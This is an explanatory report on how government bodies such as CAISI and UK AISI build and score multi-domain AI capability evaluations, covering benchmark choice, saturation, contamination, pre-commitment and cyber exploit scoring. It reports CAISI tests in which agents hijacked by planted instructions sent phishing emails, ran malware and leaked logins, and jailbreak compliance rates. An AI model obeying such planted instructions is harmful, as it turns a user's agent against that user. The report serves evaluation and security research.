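# How governments design multi-domain evaluations of AI model capabilities

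## What are multi-domain government evaluations, and who runs them?

In a multi-domain government evaluation, a public body tests an AI model on problems from several broad fields, such as cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, and usually compares the results with those of other models. The United Kingdom set up the first state body for this work in November 2023, and the United States and Japan had their own by early 2024. Before that, governments relied mostly on developers and academic researchers to learn what new models could do. The state bodies now test some models before release, under agreements with the developers, and others after release. They publish only part of what they find.

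### The basic terms

A *model* is a trained program. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text and write text in reply. Training sets the billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that determine how a model behaves. If a developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model, it is called an *open-weight model*. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. CAISI, the US testing centre, can download and examine a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it can test an unreleased American model only if the company provides it.

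A *task* is one problem, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If a model solves 30 of a benchmark's 50 tasks, it scores 60%. A *domain* is a broad field of ability, such as cybersecurity or mathematics, that evaluators measure with one or more benchmarks.

Some tasks are questions with short answers, such as "Two moles of hydrogen burn completely in plenty of oxygen. How many moles of water form?" The model writes its answer, and a scoring program gives it a point if the answer matches the key (two) and no points otherwise.

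Other tasks require a series of actions. For example, a model might be asked to repair an online shop's software that adds sales tax twice. It has to look through the files, find the faulty calculation, change it and run the program again. A language model only produces text, so it needs an *agent scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold passes the request to the model, and the model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and returns the output. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until it reports that the job is finished or uses up its budget. A scoring program then checks whether a $100 order with 10% tax comes to $110. A poor scaffold can make a good model fail, so the score on an agent task reflects both the model and the scaffold.

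### The institutions

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025. NIST (2025) said CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

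By November 2026 the centre had another new name, which heads its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page gives no date or reason for the change, but an executive order probably prompted it. President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST last edited its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), one day after the order. An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the centre was called CAISI "until recently", so the change most probably happened around October. Some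 agencies were still writing "AI" in December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre published its 2025 and 2026 evaluations under the name CAISI, which remains the convenient one.

The centre kept its mandate when it was renamed. NIST lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (starting with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), and assessing American and "adversary" systems, including searching the adversary systems for backdoors. NIST also lists guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to secure US dominance of international standards, so the centre is not neutral between American and Chinese companies. This doesn't make its scores wrong, but it is a good reason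 to read the methods and numbers before the press statements.

The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, according to a report carried by ABC News, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics worry that this could distort or suppress findings, while others think it might bring the centre more money and attention.

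The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Japan set up its own AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, and the institute has published guides on how to evaluate and red-team AI systems. All of these bodies can access unreleased systems only if developers voluntarily provide them.

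The European Commission, by contrast, has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models (those that can serve many uses) and to fine developers that refuse access. This power comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, the evaluations are for checking compliance with the law and investigating large-scale risks, not for ranking one country's models against another's.

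### Why the purpose decides the tasks

Governments test models for several reasons, and a set of tasks that serves one reason may be nearly useless for another.

One purpose of government evaluations is to find dangerous capabilities before a model is released. To learn whether a model could help someone break into a power company, for example, officials need difficult tasks that resemble the steps of a real attack. If every current model fails all of them, that is a welcome finding. Testers also want to see what the model can do, not just what it will do with its safeguards on (the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests). Developers therefore often supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Testers choose tasks based on a threat model, an account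 of who might do what harm and how. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, thought CAISI should publish what it tests for because "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them."

A comparison of national AI industries needs tasks that range in difficulty, because tasks that every model fails or every model solves can't tell the models apart. The tasks also have to cover the fields in which the models compete commercially, and the comparison should take price into account. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025, gave CAISI this job when it directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

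For procurement, the questions are narrower. A department wants to know whether a model can handle the department's own paperwork, at what cost, and whether an outsider could trick it into leaking files. These tests should leave the safeguards on, because staff will use the model that way and because turning them off would hide defects such as refusing legitimate requests. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. According to NIST, the centre supports procurement-stage evaluation under this agreement for USAi, a platform that offers AI models to federal agencies.

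### The public reports

The main published evaluations form a short series:

| Published | Model or models | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
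| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) |

For the o1 report, the American and British institutes jointly tested an American developer's model before its release. The reports after it in the table all cover Chinese models, and conclusions such as "eight months behind the frontier" come from those reports.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, set the pattern. DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention that January with R1, an open-weight model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, including public benchmarks and private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

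The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". NIST's announcement does not specify whether this is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If V3.1 solved 50 tasks in 100, the American model solved more than 60 in the first case and more than 70 in the second. CAISI also found that one of the American models cost on average 35% less than V3.1 for a similar level of performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. This is notable because DeepSeek is known for being cheap, but the finding applies only to one American model on these tasks.

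The report covered security as well as capability. CAISI tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to deploy the model. The figures for *jailbreaking*, the use of specially worded requests to get around a model's refusals, are more informative because the report gives both rates. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly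 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Finally, it measured adoption and found that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

In the same announcement, Lutnick said the report was clear "that American AI dominates", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. All the Chinese models came from one company, so the evaluation could not show how the United States compared with China's other developers, and a lead on most benchmarks in September is weak evidence of a lead the following spring. The findings on hijacking and jailbreaking concern how easily somebody can divert or misuse a model, not how capable it is. The report covered performance,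 price, security, political content and popularity, and a single verdict on "AI" leaves out most of what CAISI measured.

### What stays out of sight

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI would test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp turn for an administration that had favoured speed over guardrails. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that the agreements also allowed for tests in classified settings. CAISI has published only a handful of its evaluations, and these are unrepresentative because they largely cover models it could obtain without a developer's cooperation. The announcement soon disappeared from the government's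 website for reasons that were unclear to Reuters, whose report ARY News carried as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

Signs of a tighter policy appeared in June. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order (summarised by Gizmodo). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, responded by writing to two senior White House officials. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he praised the centre for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and urged the officials to let it publish where possible. His office highlighted this passage when it released the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

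The instruction, whatever it was, did not stop all of the centre's work. NIST lists reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 16 June and 14 August, after the Journal's story. It also lists another joint exercise with UK AISI. In November the centre released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The statement in the Associated Press story that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too strong. It may be true for American models, since the reports known to have appeared after June all deal with Chinese ones.

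The executive order behind the reported pause is Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). It also calls for a voluntary framework for evaluating these models. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The next day, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would learn the details. The framework concerns cybersecurity, and its evaluation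 standards are classified (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public as of 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration nonetheless declined to produce the key documents in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

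## How do evaluators choose domains and benchmarks?

The White House has classified its standards for testing models' cyber capabilities, but CAISI has published general advice on how to choose and run a benchmark. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI asked for feedback by 31 March and did not plan to publish the comments, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It wrote the voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems.

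NIST doesn't seem to have finished AI 800-2. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide that builds on it, still links to the January draft. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union.

### From a purpose to a set of tasks

Suppose officials want to know which of two models is better at mathematics. They first have to decide what "better at mathematics" means, because it could refer to proving new theorems, doing a company's accounts or passing a school exam. The ability that a test should measure is called a *construct*. The officials might choose the ability to solve unfamiliar high-school competition problems as their construct.

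Next they decide what would count as evidence of that ability. A correct final answer is some evidence, but a model might guess it, so they prefer problems whose answers are hard to guess. OTIS-AIME 2025, one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries.

The officials pick or write the tasks only after that, and then check whether the scores reflect mathematical ability or something else, such as formatting. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, it used a prompt from the developer that told the model how to lay out its answer. The prompt didn't change how much mathematics the model knew, but CAISI reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without it.

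This last check concerns *construct validity*, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman also use the example of mathematics, where people often make claims about a model's "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering mathematics problems. That accuracy may be good evidence of reasoning, but someone has to show that it is.

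*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of validity and applies them to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Content validity* is whether the problems cover enough of what people mean by reasoning. *Criterion validity* is whether scores on the problems agree with a standard that people already trust, such as other reasoning tests. A benchmark can have one without the other. For example, olympiad scores might correlate closely with scores on other reasoning tests even if the problems leave out reasoning about what another person knows.

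CAISI's draft deals with these problems mostly through record-keeping. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported that the centre wants evaluators to write down how they will use the results, what ability they are measuring, and whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy. A chemistry exam measures knowledge of chemistry directly, but it is a proxy for whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon. For a proxy, the International Network advises evaluators to gather evidence from threat models and subject experts that it is linked to the ability in question. It also tells them to read some of the tasks where they can.

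Many benchmark builders have not followed this basic advice. *AI benchmarking* (2025), the European Commission's summary of work by its own researchers, says that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they are trying to assess, which makes it impossible to judge whether they succeed.

Two of the public comments on AI 800-2 argue that its idea of a good objective is too narrow. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers objected to the focus on accuracy, the share of tasks a model solves. Two agents that each solve 70 out of 100 tasks are equally accurate, but one may fail the same 30 tasks every time while the other fails a different 30 in each run. A company can give the first agent's 30 failed tasks to a person, but it can't know which of the second agent's results to check. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark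 runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had barely improved. They want evaluators to treat reliability as a separate objective and run every task several times.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups were more worried about harms that nobody measures. NFHA had tested whether language models steer home buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods by race, and its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure and why. Even a careful evaluation will miss the harm if it measures the wrong thing. The groups asked NIST to support benchmarks for housing, lending, criminal justice, employment and several other fields.

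NIST may meet part of this demand in another way. In August 2026 it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that an organisation can use to build a custom assessment from its own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Each organisation decides whether its assessment will look for discrimination.

### Which domains CAISI covers

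CAISI's capability comparisons don't include any of the fields on the coalition's list as domains. The table shows the benchmarks in three CAISI reports.

| Domain | December 2025 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | July 2026 (GLM-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CVE-Bench, Cybench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | CTF-Archive-Diamond, ExploitBench |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench | SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench |
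| Science | MMLU-Pro, MMMLU, GPQA | FrontierScience, GPQA | FrontierScience, GPQA |
| Abstract reasoning | none | ARC-AGI-2 | none |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025 | SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 | SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 |

The table includes cybersecurity because CAISI's mandate covers it, and software engineering is a large commercial use of these models. But the mandate also covers biological and chemical weapons, and no benchmark in the table measures whether a model could help with either. GPQA and FrontierScience include biology and chemistry questions, but these are academic problems. The GLM-5.2 report covers sensitive biology in a separate test of whether the model refuses to answer. That test scores whether the model complies and how much detail it gives, but doesn't score accuracy.

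Ease of scoring probably explains some of the choices. A program can check a number or run code, but it can't easily judge a legal brief or a negotiation. The International Network warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that machines can score, and that they may then measure a convenient stand-in instead of the ability they cared about. It recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers.

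CAISI uses the phrase "overall capabilities" for its combined results, which cover four or five technical domains where answers are fairly easy to check. A model's lead in these domains is weak evidence of how well it drafts a letter or advises a patient.

In May, CAISI included abstract reasoning as a domain, with ARC-AGI-2 (a set of visual puzzles) as its only benchmark. By July it had dropped the domain, and it seems to have removed ARC-AGI-2 from the combined score as well. CAISI fitted the July score to 15 benchmarks, and the nine in the table plus the six older ones that the report lists separately account for all of them. The May and July scores therefore measure slightly different things under the same name. The change doesn't look like an attempt to favor American models, because DeepSeek's model had done particularly badly on ARC-AGI-2.

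### Why benchmarks get retired

Evaluators also have to replace benchmarks as models improve. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, shows why. CAISI ran or reused results for seven models. On two of the benchmarks they scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 90.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 89.8 | 65.6 |
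| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.0 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5 | 26.7 |
| gpt-oss | 85.5 | 42.2 |

MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each with ten options. In CVE-Bench, models attack software with known flaws. The seven models' scores span less than five points on MMLU-Pro but 40 points on CVE-Bench. Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 were 1.2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, but Opus 4 scored 30 points higher on CVE-Bench.

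MMLU-Pro is close to *saturation*, the point where leading models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. All seven models answer most questions correctly, so any difference comes from the remaining tenth or so. Some of those questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. If 4% of the answers in the key were wrong, for example, a flawless model would score about 96%, leaving even less room for improvement than the scores suggest.

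The small differences between models on MMLU-Pro aren't necessarily noise. The full benchmark has 12,257 questions, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, so one percentage point is more than 120 questions. But an evaluator who pays to run thousands of questions learns that the models differ slightly on a kind of question that nearly all of them can answer, so the money would be better spent on a harder benchmark.

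By July 2026 CAISI had moved MMLU-Pro to a list of "historical" benchmarks, along with MMMLU, Humanity's Last Exam, Cybench, CVE-Bench and Breakpoint. It no longer reports new models' scores on them but still uses the old results to compute the combined score. CVE-Bench is on the list even though it separated the models well in December. Perhaps newer models had also begun to score too high for it to separate them, or perhaps CAISI preferred the 285 difficult challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond.

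The evaluators kept the mathematics benchmarks, although these now look at least as saturated as MMLU-Pro did. On OTIS-AIME 2025, the seven models in the Kimi report scored from 58.3% to 91.9%. The five models in the July table, most of them much newer, scored from 97.1% to 100%, a difference of less than one of the test's 30 problems. The spread was 2.2 points on PUMaC 2024 and 3.7 on SMT 2025. These tests can still help evaluators measure older and weaker models, but evaluators can no longer learn much from them about which leading model is best at mathematics.

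Retiring a benchmark is less risky if the domain has others, because two tests meant to measure the same ability can disagree. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored nearly 14 points higher than DeepSeek on CVE-Bench, but both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, the other cyber benchmark. If CAISI had used only one of them, it would have reported either substantial progress or none. Cybench has just 40 tasks, so luck may explain part of the disagreement, but the two benchmarks also require somewhat different skills.

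Among the other domains, Kimi was strongest in mathematics. It scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, the highest of the seven models, and 84.3% on OTIS-AIME 2025, behind only GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it solved 56.2%, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models.

The report also covered political content and popularity. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. CAISI had added questions to this test since September and warned that the scores were not directly comparable with the earlier ones, a problem that changing a test causes in every domain. A month after its release, Kimi had only a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek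 R1 had at the same age.

### Contamination and held-out tests

A high score may also mean that a model has seen the test. Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, including benchmarks published there. People post solutions as well, and filtering all of this out is hard even for a developer who tries, as the forum post *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out. The presence of test tasks or their answers in training data is called *contamination*, and it can happen without anyone cheating. A contaminated model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it will do on new problems.

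An agent with internet access may also look up the solution during the test. According to Smith, CAISI's draft describes the decision to allow access as especially consequential.

One defence is to keep using new tasks. LiveCodeBench, for example, takes problems from current programming competitions, so the problems are newer than the models' training data. But the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if the tasks change, scores from different periods can't be compared directly unless someone adjusts for the change in difficulty.

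The other defence is a *held-out benchmark*, whose tasks the evaluator keeps from the public. Some evaluators publish part of a benchmark and hold back the rest. If a model scores 80% on the published tasks and 60% on equally difficult hidden ones, the 20-point gap is a rough measure of how much exposure to the published tasks raised its score.

A lower score on a private benchmark than on a public one is not enough to show contamination. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering benchmark, and 44% on PortBench, a private one that CAISI built. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored almost the same, at 73% and 41%. Both models may have seen the public tasks, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and tests something different. The low PortBench scores are still good evidence of what these models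 can't do.

Keeping tasks private is also difficult. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so the tasks stay with CAISI. It reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it has to send the text of private tasks outside its own servers every time it tests one of them. CAISI's agreements with those companies may well forbid them to keep the text or train on it, but any leak would help the American models. ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" tasks carry an acknowledged risk of leaking because a limited number of third parties may have seen them.

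NIST has started a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it announced on 27 July 2026. AITE tests models only on *blind* datasets, meaning that the developers have not seen them. According to NIST (2026), an organisation with unpublished data can submit it with a meaningful task and learn how leading models do on its own problem. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST scores the models and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty.

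NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks as quantum dot control (quantum dots are tiny structures that can trap single electrons), human genome variant curation (reviewing reported differences in DNA) and public safety visual event recognition. All three test whether a model that takes in both images and text can interpret pictures. CAISI's suite, by contrast, consists of tasks in text and code. AITE's tasks are also closer to the work of particular specialists.

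AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. For now, NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

### Choosing the benchmarks before seeing the results

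Even accurate scores on uncontaminated tests can mislead if someone selects which ones to report. For example, two models might be equally good overall, with each leading on 10 of 20 benchmarks. If one developer publishes only the 10 on which its model leads, readers will see that model ahead on every benchmark. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists selectively reported information among the dangers for governments that lack well-designed evaluations of their own.

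*Pre-commitment* means choosing the benchmarks before seeing the results and then reporting every result. This can change how capable a model appears. CAISI says it pre-committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's suite it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

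CAISI and DeepSeek seem to disagree mostly about which benchmarks to count. CAISI reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported for its model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It found the model's largest weaknesses on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

CAISI's own chart of this contrast needs some care, though. It sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI committed to the full suite in advance, but it evidently chose the benchmarks for that half of the chart by their results. The full table is more mixed:

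| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | −17 |

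V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but was clearly behind in abstract reasoning and most multi-step agent tasks. DeepSeek's claim was therefore fair for science and mathematics but wrong as a general statement. CAISI's verdict is better supported, but it depends on how much weight the agent tasks and abstract reasoning puzzles deserve. Scores on the mathematics tests were also so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly have shown a large American lead if there was one.

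Committing to a benchmark suite in advance still leaves evaluators to choose what goes in it. When CAISI fixed this suite, it already knew from its 2025 evaluation that the American lead was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, and it has since added PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench in those domains. CAISI may have chosen them because they favor American models, or because models still had plenty of room to improve in those domains. The results alone can't settle which explanation is right. CAISI could make its commitment easier to check by publishing a dated list of benchmarks before it tests the next model. Readers can already do a rough check by comparing each report's suite with the previous one, which shows that abstract reasoning has been dropped.

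### Can anyone check a held-out result?

Outsiders can't rerun a private test. If CAISI reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 44% of PortBench, DeepSeek can't check whether the tasks were fair or the scoring program worked. The lack of outside checks matters more because CAISI's mandate includes supporting American companies.

Honest mistakes in private tests can also go unnoticed for longer. The Princeton researchers found scoring errors in τ-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service. On a corrected subset, nearly every agent appeared better at predicting its own successes and failures. The researchers could find the errors because they had access to the tasks, but only the evaluator can catch such errors in a private benchmark.

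The usual argument for keeping tasks private is that publishing them would make them useless. Different laboratories can run a public benchmark and get the same inflated score, so their agreement doesn't show that the score is meaningful. This is a good reason to keep some tests private, but it doesn't justify asking readers to take those tests on trust.

An evaluator can help outsiders judge a private benchmark by publishing sample tasks, the scoring rules and records of what the models did, and by releasing the full set of tasks once it retires the benchmark. It can also let a second institution run the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement. CAISI reproduced developers' public scores, which shows that it had set the models up properly, but not that its private tasks are sound. It has also promised a detailed description of PortBench.

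In practice the objection applies to a small part of CAISI's capability results. Eight of the nine benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 table are public, and the ninth, PortBench, is private. An outside laboratory with enough money could therefore rerun most of the comparison. But because the eight are public, developers' training data may already contain tasks from any of them.

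## How are cybersecurity tasks built and scored?

In the GLM-5.2 report, the two cybersecurity benchmarks disagreed about which American model was better. CAISI gave these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Developer | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | 48.4 | 38.1 |
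| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 39.3 | 21.4 |

GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond but more than 16 points lower on ExploitBench. The two benchmarks contain different problems and score them differently. CTF-Archive-Diamond gives all-or-nothing credit for each challenge, while ExploitBench gives credit for every stage a model reaches. The British institute also uses simulated company networks, where testers count how many steps of an attack a model completes.

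### All or nothing

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind some protection. For example, they might give the player a small program with a deliberate flaw that reveals the flag when exploited. The player submits the flag, and a scoring program checks it. People play these challenges competitively, so evaluators have many to choose from.

CAISI took CTF-Archive-Diamond's 285 challenges from a training platform developed by Arizona State University. The score is the percentage of challenges a model solves. Each challenge is worth about a third of a percentage point, compared with 2.5 points for each of the 40 in Cybench.

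Scoring by flag takes little effort and the result is hard to dispute, although a correct flag doesn't prove that the model solved the challenge as intended (some Cybench challenges have unintended solutions). But a model that does nine-tenths of the work scores zero, the same as one that never started. This matters less when a benchmark has many challenges of varying difficulty, because a slightly better model will usually finish a few more of them.

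UK AISI has a similar suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also led by a small margin on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

CVE-Bench tasks are also scored pass or fail, but they come from real web applications. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws.) *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) cites 13% as the best result in the paper that introduced CVE-Bench. In CAISI's 2025 results, Opus 4 scored 66.7%. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the testing conditions may also have differed.

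### Credit for each stage

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show where a model got stuck. Its 41 tasks are all known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target, and for each of these flaws Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to run the attacker's own code.

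The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark awards up to 16 capability flags per task, which are more like boxes on a checklist than pieces of hidden text. They fall into five tiers:

| Tier | What the exploit has to do | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | Make V8 run the flawed code | 2 |
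| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| 3 | Gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage | 4 |
| 2 | Read or change memory outside the sandbox, or learn where things are stored there | 5 |
| 1 (highest) | Take over what the program does next, or run the attacker's own code | 2 |

The scoring program runs each exploit and checks what it does, so a model gets no credit for claiming success. The tests use secret values that change each time, and an exploit has to work in three rounds to earn a flag.

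CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures, so a model that has taken over programs can score about the same as one that has not. Suppose one model triggers the flaw on all 41 tasks but gets no further. It captures 5 of the 16 flags on each task and scores 31%. Another model takes over the program and runs its own code on 13 tasks, capturing all 16 flags on each, but captures none on the other 28. It scores 32%.

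The flags also count equally, even though the later ones take much more work. On the tasks where Mythos Preview completed every tier, it had usually finished the three lower ones by about turn 60 (a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool), but it needed between 110 and 200 turns to run its own code. The top and bottom tiers each have two flags, though Lee and Brumley describe the bottom tier as mostly an exercise in reading the patch.

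### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

CTF-Archive-Diamond covers many small puzzles, while ExploitBench covers a single, heavily defended program. This difference, and not just the scoring rules, may explain why the two benchmarks give conflicting results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

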